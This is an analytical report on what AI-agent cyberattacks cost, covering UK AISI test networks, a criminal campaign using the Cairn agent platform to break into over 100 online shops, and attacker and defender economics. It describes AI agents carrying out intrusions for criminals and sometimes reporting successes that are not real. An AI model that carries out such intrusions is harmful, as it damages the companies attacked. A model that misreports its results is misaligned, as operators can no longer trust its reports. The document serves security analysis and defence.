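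Some features of the test made the attack cheaper than it would be in practice. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network's machines had automatic protection, but nobody was monitoring it and responding to alerts. One of Windows' main security features was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents reach protected systems from their starting point without first breaking into the machines exposed to the internet. According to Help Net Security, AISI thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or human help could improve the results.

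A watchful security team would raise the cost, because a 15-hour run gives defenders time to notice it. If defenders stopped half the runs, each success would cost up to about $340, twice as much. If they stopped nine out of ten, it would cost up to $1,680, the price of 28 hours of a professional's time. These figures assume the company doesn't tighten its defences after the first attack. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks.

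### The Cairn campaign

In September 2026, the security company Gambit Security reported that criminals attacking online marketplaces had used several programs for coordinating AI agents, including Cairn, a free, open-source platform. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the internet for other copies and describes what he found in *Inside Cairn* (2026). Operators control Cairn through a web page, and many had left theirs open to anyone. More than 20 of these control panels appeared to belong to criminals. Others belonged to legitimate security testers, whose clients' weaknesses were also visible.

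Cairn can be used for hacking and other tasks. For each project, the user gives it a starting point and a goal. Agents post what they discover on a shared board, decide what to try next and continue until they reach the goal. A person can add hints to the board, but doesn't have to. In hacking, a project is one attempt on a target by a group of cooperating agents, so its cost is the cost of one run.

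The most active group wrote its instructions in Chinese and used 14 of the panels. It accounted for 1,139 of the 1,269 projects that NorForge tracked, according to *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts*. The group targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. Fagerland quotes one task whose targets had traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million. A program had already checked that a customer could place an order at these shops. He thinks the group wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems to make money from it later.

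The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, which carries the Reuters report on the campaign, reports that it began on September 25. By mid-October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had compromised those of more than 100 companies. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and successful intrusions typically took around 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the tokens cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 per successful intrusion.

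If each of its 1,139 projects took 23 hours, the group would have had to run about 50 at a time to finish them in three weeks. Failed projects may have been shorter or longer, and one project ran for more than five days.

### How solid the $50 is

Fagerland estimated that AI use cost about $50 per successful attack. The estimate starts from an average of about $5 per project, including projects that failed or that the operator stopped early, according to *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), a Russian report. About 10% of projects succeeded, which gives $50 per success. NorForge had no record of actual token use, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, and the figure excludes the campaign's other costs.

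The 10% success rate is an average over three groups of attackers with different goals. For the Chinese-speaking group alone, 100 successes in 1,200 attempts would be a rate of 8.3%, and at $5 per attempt each success would cost $60. Dividing $5,000 by 1,200 attempts gives $4.17 per attempt instead of $5. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about how many tokens the agents used.

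The identity of the model is also a guess, though a good one. The name of the software that carried out the tasks combined Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and users can connect Claude Code to other developers' models. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* cautions that it is very difficult to determine which models the attacker used.

If the agents used V4.1 Flash, $5 is plausible for a project that lasts most of a day. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, the earlier example run of 200 steps and 41.9 million tokens would cost about 25 cents, so $5 would pay for 20 such runs, or more than 800 million tokens. The same 20 runs would cost almost $250 with Claude Opus 5.5. If the attackers used Anthropic's models for even a small part of the work, or bought them at list price, the cost could be several times Fagerland's estimate. If they used stolen access,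 the cost could be lower.

The number of successes is uncertain too, because the panels recorded what the agents had reported, and agents sometimes report successes that aren't real. Reuters reviewed the panels, identified victims and contacted them. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said it had contained the threat and that the attack had hit a separate site with only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a report about a site run by a supplier. Two smaller businesses confirmed break-ins, and the others Reuters contacted did not reply.

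The Business Times reports that Reuters could not establish to what extent the attackers had taken data, which affects the attackers' income as well as the victims. A backdoor into a support site costs the same $50 as access to a busy online shop, but it may be worth nothing to an attacker who wants payment details. If only one break-in in ten led to a payment system, each useful one would cost about $500.

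Labour probably adds little to the cost. The group seems to have generated its tasks automatically, so even 20 hours at $60 an hour spent choosing targets and setting up the panels would add only $12 to each of 100 successes. Turning access into money could take much more work.

The group also put little effort into its own security. Its open panels exposed victims' names, weaknesses and stolen login details, and a scanner confirmed that 11% of the secrets it detected there still worked, according to *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний*. Other criminals could have used them for free. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* adds that the controls for stopping, restarting and redirecting projects were also visible, although NorForge did not test whether they worked without a login.

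This carelessness makes the campaign informative. Reports of computer crime usually begin with a victim, so they count successes and leave out failed attempts. Fagerland could see both, which made it possible to calculate a success rate. But the findings may not be typical, because they describe attackers who did not protect their panels. More careful groups may choose other models and targets.

Two other campaigns had very different results, but neither has a count of attempts and tokens from which to calculate a cost per success. Gambit documented attacks with AI agents that breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. In the other campaign, Palo Alto Networks, a security company, watched an agent fail against its first target because of how the owner had configured that target. The agent then searched ten families of software products for other known flaws. The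 company judged the campaign's impact to be limited.

### What human testers cost

The best direct comparison between agents and people on a real network is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). A penetration test is an authorised attack to find weaknesses so the owner can fix them. Ten professionals, six existing agents and a new agent scaffold called ARTEMIS tested the same university network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections.

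ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid flaws, and 82% of its reports were correct. Most of the professionals did better than the existing agents, so much of ARTEMIS's advantage came from its scaffold. ARTEMIS was good at checking many machines systematically and working on several at once, but it raised more false alarms than the professionals did and struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface.

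The cheaper of two versions of the AI agent ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional. It therefore costs less per genuine flaw if it finds more than 30% as many per hour as the professional does. The other version cost about $59 an hour, so it would have to find nearly as many as the professional to be worth using. The $60 rate is based on a salary of about $125,000 a year. Companies usually pay a testing firm a higher hourly rate, which also covers the firm's overheads and profit.

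These are costs per hour of work, and the study counted flaws found, not networks taken over, but they help put the other figures in proportion. The $168 for a median run on Zero Energy would pay a professional for less than three hours, and the $5 that Fagerland estimated for one attempt on a website would pay for five minutes. A person who spent one hour on each site and succeeded as often as the agents, about one time in ten, would cost $600 per success, 12 times as much as the agents did.

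A skilled person would probably succeed more often than one time in ten, at least on sites worth the effort. But no one would pay professionals to try 1,200 shops in three weeks for a hundred footholds of unknown value. The agents' low cost matters most for attacks that would not be worth a person's time.

### Why the figures don't form a trend

The Last Ones cost an estimated $1,120 to $1,420 in April 2026 and $410 to $710 with the newer checkpoint in May. The Cairn campaign cost about $50 in October, and the median run on Zero Energy cost $168 in December. These are three different attacks, so the more than 20-fold drop from April to October and the more than threefold rise by December don't show how the cost of an intrusion changed.

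| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | Cairn campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Access to the company network | Access to the network, but no login | A public website |
| Goal | Take over the whole network | Administrative control of the research division | Run code on the web server and keep access |
| Defences | No active ones | Automatic protection, no human response | Whatever each owner had |
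| Model | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Success rate | 6 of 10 | 12 of 12 | About 10% |
| Cost per success | $410–$710, from list prices | $168, median | About $50, estimated |

The attack in the Cairn campaign ended roughly where The Last Ones begins. An attacker would need both parts to take over a company from the outside, but adding $50 to $710 doesn't give the price of the whole attack, because the cheap agents got into only the easiest twelfth of a long list of shops. An online shop's server may also have no connection to the company's internal network, and SharkNinja's support site was separate in this way.

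The choice of targets also affects the success rate. AISI gives every model the same network, so a failure there is evidence about the model. The Cairn agents failed at about nine in ten sites, but some of those sites may have had no usable weakness, like most of the smart contracts that GPT-5 scanned.

The costs are also based on different kinds of evidence. AISI measured the tokens its agents used on Zero Energy, while Fagerland had to estimate token use. AISI also removed the safeguards from OpenAI's models, which an ordinary customer can't do.

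Costs can be compared within one column of the table. On Zero Energy, the cost fell from $429 to $168 between two OpenAI models given the same network and goal. A similar comparison for live attacks would need two campaigns by similar attackers against similar sites, with failures counted in both.

It would also help to have the models that criminals use attack the simulated networks. DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro did not finish The Last Ones. V4.1 Flash, the model behind the $50 break-ins, is newer but may well fail too. It would then have no finite cost per success on a network that GPT-5.5 took over for less than $300.

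## When attackers gain more from cheaper attempts and when from more reliable ones

The agents in the Cairn campaign probably cost about $5 per site and failed at nine sites out of ten. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 per run on Zero Energy and never failed. The better choice for an attacker depends mainly on what they lose when an attempt fails, beyond the money spent on tokens. Several calculations below use invented round numbers, only to illustrate how the comparison works.

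### When a failure costs only tokens

If the only downside of a failed attempt is the money spent on it, a success costs *c* / *p* on average, where *c* is the cost of an attempt and *p* is the success rate. Halving the cost of an attempt therefore helps the attacker as much as doubling the success rate. At $5 per attempt and a success rate of 10%, a success costs $50 on average, and either change lowers that to $25.

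When more than half of attempts succeed, the success rate can no longer double, so better reliability can't save attackers as much as halving the price of each attempt. At a success rate of 80%, perfect reliability would cut the cost per successful attack by 20%, while half-price attempts would cut it by 50%.

Halving the cost of a run is as valuable as doubling its success rate only if the attacker also has more targets than it can afford to attack. Suppose instead that the attacker tries each target on a fixed list once, at cost *c* and with success rate *p*, and gains *V* from each success. The average profit per target is *pV* − *c*. Halving the cost raises it to *pV* − *c*/2, and doubling the success rate raises it to 2*pV* − *c*, which is twice as much. When GPT-5 scanned 2,849 new smart contracts, it found flaws worth $3,694 at a cost of $3,476, for a profit of $218. Halving the cost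 would have raised the profit to $1,956, and finding twice as many flaws of the same average value would have raised it to $3,912.

Cheap runs can make up most of this difference if repeated tries at the same target are independent. Two half-price tries with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance of at least one success, compared with 20% for one try by an agent twice as reliable. But runs against the same target often end the same way, as in the coding tests, where an agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks.

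### When a failure can be expensive

The owner of a target may notice an attempt and close the way in, or investigators may trace it to the attacker. If each try carries a probability *q* of a loss *L*, then

expected cost per success = (*c* + *qL*) / *p*

Suppose an attacker pays $100 per try, succeeds 30% of the time and has a 20% chance of losing $20,000 on each try. The expected loss is $4,000 per try, 40 times the price of the run. The table shows this attacker's cost per success, first if any try can bring the loss and then if only failed tries can. In the second case, the expected loss per try is (1 − *p*)*qL* instead of *qL*.

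| | Any try can bring the loss | Only failed tries can |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $13,667 | $9,667 |
| Half the price per try | $13,500 | $9,500 |
| Half the chance of the loss | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Twice the success rate | $6,833 | $2,833 |

Halving the price of an attempt cuts the cost of a successful attack by only 1% to 2%. Doubling the success rate halves that cost in the first case and cuts it by 71% in the second, because a more reliable agent also has fewer failures for anyone to notice. At least in the first case, halving the attention an agent attracts saves nearly as much as doubling its success rate.

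Even a modest loss reduces the benefit of cheaper attempts. If *L* were only $500, the expected loss per run would equal the run's $100 price. Halving the price would then save 25%, while doubling the success rate would still save 50% if any attempt, successful or not, can bring the loss.

The same new model can therefore be a poor buy for one attacker and a good one for another. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's prices rose 2.5-fold, and the average success rate on Irregular's long attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. If both models used the same number of tokens, an attacker who pays only for tokens would pay 14% more per success with GPT-6 Astra. For an attacker who pays $100 per try with the older model and also risks the $20,000, the cost per success would fall from about $15,200 to $7,200. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs appear to use fewer tokens, so it may well be cheaper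 for both attackers, but the token savings would be small relative to the second attacker's total costs.

### Six models on the same contracts

Any cost that recurs with every attempt has the same effect as an expected loss. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) tested an agent called A1 on 36 smart contract flaws that thieves had exploited between 2021 and 2025. Each of six language models ran twice on every flaw and could test an exploit up to five times per run. Their economic analysis added $3 per contract for infrastructure. The first two columns of figures in the table are theirs, and the last two are calculated from them.

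| Model | Mean cost of a run | Success rate | Cost per success, tokens only | Cost per success with $3 added per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | $3.59 | 54.2% | $6.62 | $12.16 |
| o3 | $0.35 | 43.1% | $0.81 | $7.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.56 | 25.0% | $2.24 | $14.24 |
| Qwen3 MoE | $0.03 | 18.1% | $0.17 | $16.74 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.10 | 16.7% | $0.60 | $18.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.03 | 15.3% | $0.20 | $19.80 |

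If only token costs are counted, the open-weight Qwen3 has the lowest cost per success, about a fortieth of o3-pro's. Adding $3 to the cost of each run almost reverses the order. OpenAI's o3 then has the lowest cost per success, and o3-pro, by far the most expensive model per run, comes second.

All 36 contracts had flaws. If only one contract in a thousand did, every cost per success in the table would be about a thousand times higher. In their own analysis, Gervais and Zhou used higher run costs, capped the income from an exploit at $20,000, and found that o3-pro could make a profit even when one contract in a thousand was vulnerable, while Gemini 2.5 Flash needed at least three in a thousand.

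### When the attacker has only a few tries

Some attackers can't buy more attempts. A stolen password stops working when its owner changes it, and a software maker can fix a previously unknown flaw once someone notices an attack that uses it. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of succeeding at least once in *n* tries. With two tries, an agent that succeeds on 30% of tries has a 51% chance, and one that succeeds on 60% has an 84% chance. Cheaper runs would not change either figure. The weaker agent would need about five tries to match the stronger agent's 84%.

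More often, the attacker doesn't know in advance how many tries there will be. Suppose that the owner notices each failed try with probability *q* and then shuts the attacker out. A try ends the attack in success with probability *p* and in discovery with probability (1 − *p*)*q*, and otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of getting in before discovery is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

If each failed attempt has a 20% chance of ending the attack, an agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 36% chance of succeeding before that happens. The chance rises to 68% for an agent that succeeds on 30% of attempts and 88% for one that succeeds on 60%. Making attempts free would not improve these odds. Fewer failures also leave fewer traces for investigators, although a single noisy success can leave many.

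### Cost-sensitive and failure-sensitive attackers

Irregular similarly distinguishes attackers who can try again from those who can't. Groups with limited money that target many systems care about cost, because most of their attempts can fail without consequences. Proving who was behind an attack is hard, and defenders have to pick out the real threats from a mass of failed attempts and ordinary traffic. These groups can afford an operation that costs $100 or even $1,000, so cost per success is a good measure of the danger they pose.

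When a state-backed group attacks one particular live system, a failed attempt can cause a political or legal crisis, prompt the target to strengthen its defences, or close off that way in for good. Irregular thinks the chance of succeeding within a few attempts may matter more than cost to these attackers, and that evaluators also need to ask how much exposure the attackers can tolerate.

The same attackers can gain more from cheaper attempts at one stage of an attack and from more reliable ones at another. Heelan points out that an agent can search for an exploit on the attacker's own copy of the software, fail as often as the budget allows and use only what works. Breaking in, moving between machines and taking data happen on the victim's network, where one wrong action can end the operation. He doubts that his experiments show much about those steps, since they measured what agents can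 do by using more tokens on a search. He suggests watching whether companies manage to sell agents that run other companies' production systems without human help. Those agents face a similar problem, since one mistake can delete a live database.

Cheap runs during preparation can also make the live attack more reliable. Cheng and colleagues describe an exploit that Claude Mythos Preview wrote for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It works almost every time, while the publicly known exploits for that flaw work only some of the time. They note that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, so stability matters in exploits that people buy and sell. An agent with a low success rate can therefore still produce a dependable exploit if the attacker can test it offline. Offline testing isn't possible when the attacker has no copy of the target, as with most company networks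 and many websites.

### Targets that were not worth attacking before

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a 2010 paper by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, uses the economics of attacks to explain why most people who neglect security come to no harm. It separates scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which require effort for each victim. For example, once the equipment for sending deceptive emails is in place, sending ten million costs hardly more than sending five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on Herley's presentation.

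A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so each victim has to be worth more. Wealth is so concentrated that, by Herley's figures, fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average, so a targeted attacker who needs victims with above-average wealth ignores almost everyone.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) applies the same reasoning to weak passwords. Trying a pet's name as the password may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Nobody carries out an attack that loses money on average, even if it would work on a particular person.

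Agents change this because they can work on each victim for the price of the tokens they use. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) had language models search half a million emails from 150 Enron employees for passwords and other sensitive information. The cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. A person spending ten seconds on each email would need almost 1,400 hours, which would cost about $83,000 at $60 an hour. A conventional scanning program cost only $1.50, but the language model found about twice as many passwords with fewer false alarms. The researchers calculated that the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

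An agent's costs still rise with the number of victims, so its attacks are not scalable in Herley's sense. But the cost per victim is now low enough for an attacker to put effort into targeting ordinary people. Carlini and colleagues describe this as combining breadth with depth, whereas attackers previously had to choose between them.

They expect the same change for software with few users. In their formula, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. A program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with ten million, but not a thousand times easier, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. If each victim brings in 10 cents, an attacker who spends $1,000 on an exploit needs 10,000 victims to break even. At $20, Steven Yu's estimate for finding a flaw in a WordPress plugin, 200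 victims would be enough.

A target is worth attacking if its value exceeds the expected cost per success, which is the break-even value. Lowering that cost by any means therefore makes more targets worthwhile. How many more depends on how value is distributed. In a power-law distribution, the number of targets worth more than *v* falls in proportion to *v*^−α. An exponent α just above 1 gives Herley's figure of about 2% of people with above-average wealth. At that exponent, halving the break-even value roughly doubles the number of worthwhile targets. In the comparison of agents with a professional who spends an hour on each website, the agents lowered the cost per success from $600 to $50. This would make about 12 times as many targets worthwhile, if the money an attacker can take from a website follows the same distribution as wealth.

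Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that defenders have long relied on what it calls attacker scarcity. Sophisticated attacks need rare skills, and the few people who have them choose valuable targets, so a software company with 50 employees is relatively safe even if its defences are poor. Irregular thinks this protection may be ending because agents are beginning to do the work that used to require specialists. It doesn't expect agents to replace attackers entirely, but an agent that speeds up the most difficult step already lets the same people attack more targets.

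The Cairn campaign, with more than 1,200 sites, fits this account. But Irregular's evidence comes from tests, which measure skill and don't count attacks. In public records, the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack has not noticeably shortened. Irregular also sells the kind of testing that would matter more if its argument were right. The shortage of people who can write exploits does seem to be ending, but other things an attacker needs may still be scarce.

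### When another stage limits the attacker

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a way to look for those remaining limits. It divides an attack into seven stages, from studying the target to acting on the attacker's final goal, and considers the time, labour and knowledge each stage requires and how easily an attacker can repeat it against other targets. A bottleneck is a stage that is hard to get past and so gives defenders a good opportunity to stop the attack. The researchers argue that AI is most dangerous where it greatly reduces the time, labour and knowledge needed to get past a bottleneck.

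Researchers started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven common types of attack and built 50 challenges around the bottlenecks in them. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from the winter of 2024–25, solved 12 of the 50. Its success rate was highest (40%) in operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and lowest (6.25%) in finding and exploiting flaws. Newer models have since become very good at writing exploits, so that stage is now less likely to be the bottleneck.

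Some arithmetic shows why a cheap exploit may not make an attack cheap. Suppose that access to a site costs *c*₁ / *p*₁, and that turning the access into money then costs *c*₂ and works with probability *p*₂. The cost per paying success is

(*c*₁ / *p*₁ + *c*₂) / *p*₂

Snorre Fagerland estimated that access cost $50 in the Cairn campaign. If an attacker pays that much for access and then spends eight hours at $60 an hour on a plan that works half the time, the average cost per attack that brings in money is $1,060, including failed attempts. The table shows how much different improvements would save.

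| | Cost per paying success | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1,060 | – |
| Half the token price, or twice as many break-ins per try | $1,010 | 5% |
| Free break-ins | $960 | 9% |
| Half the labour needed to make money | $580 | 45% |
| A plan that always works | $530 | 50% |

A reliable last stage saves an attacker the most because a failure there wastes everything spent so far. Thieves can steal bank logins by the million, but emptying the accounts takes people willing to move the money, so cheaper break-ins and more reliable ones help these thieves equally little. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* similarly argues that criminals who attack internet users have finite gains and costs above zero, and need methods that scale.

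The Enron experiment suggests that agents may also take over this last stage, since choosing what to demand from a victim largely involves reading. If an agent could do the eight hours of work for $5, with the same chance of success, a paying success would cost $110. Breaking in would again account for most of the cost, so making it cheaper or more reliable would be worth nearly as much as in the simple formula.

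### What the smart-contract results can and cannot settle

The smart-contract tests offer some evidence on whether ability or low cost matters more. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on thefts that happened after the models' training data ended, simulated revenue rose from about $5,000 to $4.6 million in a year, a 920-fold increase. Over the last six months of that period, the tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by a factor of 3.4. These figures don't establish that greater ability mattered hundreds of times more than lower cost, because they measure different things over different periods.

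The two figures measure different things, though. Revenue is the amount the agents took in up to eight runs per contract, before subtracting the cost of the runs. Using fewer tokens could hardly affect it, except by helping an agent finish within the hour. The researchers warn that the test can't be used to calculate profit, because every contract in it was already known to be vulnerable.

The revenue figure does reflect the value of greater ability. The share of contracts that models could exploit rose from 2% to 55.88% (19 of 34). One contract in 34 would be 2.9%, so the 2% probably represents one contract, or an average of less than one. If it was one, the number of exploited contracts rose 19-fold, and the average taken from each rose 48-fold, from $5,000 to about $242,000.

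Most of that second increase came from the two contracts that made up 92% of the value. The other 17 were worth about $370,000 together, or 74 times the starting revenue, and including the two large ones multiplied the total by more than 12. None of the study's measures of exploit complexity correlated meaningfully with revenue, which depended mainly on how much money the contract held.

Once an attacker finds a very valuable target, the cost of a run hardly matters. For the contract from which Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, raising the chance of success by one percentage point would be worth $35,000, ten times the cost of GPT-5's entire scan. Cheap runs matter earlier, when the attacker doesn't know which contracts are vulnerable and has to try thousands.

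The newer results with Mythos Preview are consistent with this. Cheng and colleagues estimate that revenue doubled every 1.1 months before Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since. Mythos Preview's lead over the next model came largely from a contract that no other model could exploit in eight tries. A few more tries might have helped the other models, but eight failures suggest a lack of skill as much as bad luck. Xiao and colleagues had already found that the strongest models gained less from repeated runs than models did a year earlier.

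To answer the question, a test would need to count the cost of every run, include contracts without flaws and give each model the same budget. The scan of new contracts met the first two conditions, but each model found only two flaws, too few to compare the models.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can run the same agents against their own systems. A failed run costs them only the tokens, and they can repeat it as often as their budget allows. Defenders therefore benefit fully from cheaper runs, as bulk attackers do, whereas an attacker who fears detection hardly benefits from them during the live part of an attack.

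Repeated runs also help defenders with their hardest task, finding every flaw. If a program has ten flaws and each run has a 50% chance of finding each one, five independent runs miss at least one flaw 27% of the time, and ten runs 1% of the time. Flaws that the model can never find will remain, but an attacker with the same model can't find them either, though a stronger model may find them later.

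Irregular expects attackers to gain more because they can pick the weakest point, while defenders have to review every change, alert and incident. Defenders also have to check and repair the flaws they find. The WordPress flaw that took $20 to find costs a defender $50–$80 once someone has checked it by hand, not counting repairs. Halving the token price would cut that only to $40–$70, while an attacker who can test the exploit automatically would pay $10 instead of $20.

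Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried to help defenders. In Project Glasswing, about 50 companies and other organisations used Mythos Preview to check their own software, and Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Open-source developers had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some developers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

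In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) called the data "fishy" because so few flaws had been fixed, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. He also disputes that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic had explained that the number of fixes was low because it was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw, because it misses some fixes that developers don't announce, and because the developers were overloaded. It withholds details because publishing them would help attackers before users have updated. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the claims, but the independent security firms Anthropic hired confirmed about 91% of the 1,752 serious reports that they and Anthropic had assessed.

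Companies that repair their own code fixed flaws faster than open-source projects did. Customers of a security tool based on Claude Opus 4.7 fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference to the fact that volunteers maintain much open-source software and must coordinate each fix with the person who reported the flaw. A defender with staff and control over the code can benefit from cheap runs almost immediately.

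*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) uses queueing theory to simulate a company as a network of connected systems with a limited capacity to repair them. If the company learns of flaws faster than it can check them, fix them and deploy the fixes, its backlog grows without limit. For example, a company that learns of 30 flaws a week and fixes 20 adds 10 to its backlog each week. If AI doubles both rates, it adds 20. Attackers with similar agents are likely to find many of the same flaws, although being in the backlog doesn't itself make a flaw more dangerous.

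*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a related result with a different mathematical model, in which attackers, discoveries and patches each have their own rate. The defence is limited by the slower of discovery and patching, and speeding up attackers and defenders by the same proportion can still shift the balance between them. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up patching so much that discovery becomes the limiting step, and the number of exploits then grows without bound. Both papers assume the rates in their models, so they show what can go wrong but not that it has.

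Defenders led in the 23 matches between attacking and defending agents in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), fixing 54.3% of the flaws while attackers gained initial access through 28.3%. The lead was no longer statistically significant when a successful defence also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion. The paper interprets this as a balance between the two sides, but with only 23 matches, a sizeable advantage for either could go undetected.

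Tests that put a dollar value on agents' work disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. *BountyBench* (2025) values discoveries and repairs by the rewards attached to real flaws. DeepSeek R1 earned $125 for finding flaws, at a token cost of $115, and $4,319 for fixing them, at a cost of $46. These figures leave out the extra care needed to satisfy a patch's reviewers. Gervais and Zhou reach the opposite conclusion for smart contracts, where an attacker breaks even if an exploit is worth $6,000 and a defender only at $60,000. One would expect this tenfold gap if the reward for reporting a flaw were a tenth of what a thief could take. The gap applies to researchers who live on such rewards, but a contract's owner would save the full amount and should be willing to spend as much as the thief.

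Speed matters to these defenders too. In Gervais and Zhou's paper, o3-pro's chance of success falls from 46.5% with immediate detection to 27.0% after one day and 21.0% after seven. A week's delay therefore removes more than half the chance of success, and most of that loss occurs on the first day. The paper's summary gives a larger drop, from 86–89% with immediate detection to 6–21% after a week, but the first range covers only the chance that the agent finishes before the theft, while the second also includes the chance that it finds the flaw.

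The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says AI can be a net benefit to security if defenders adopt it at least as quickly as attackers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) contrasts this with research on organisations with little money and old systems, which face better-equipped attackers but can't make use of AI defences. These organisations are also the low-value targets that become worth attacking when attacks are cheap. Finding more of their flaws helps them little if nobody can fix them.

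Such organisations can still make attacks less profitable without waiting for patches, for example by requiring a second login step, keeping logs and preventing one compromised machine from giving access to the rest. The benefit depends on the attacker. Monitoring that raises the chance of a $20,000 loss from 20% to 40% would increase the cost per success for the attacker in the earlier example from $13,667 to $27,000. It would not raise costs for a bulk attacker with nothing to lose unless it also stopped some attempts. For that attacker, halving the success rate from 10% to 5% raises the cost per success from $50 to $100, which may be more than a thief could make from a small online shop.
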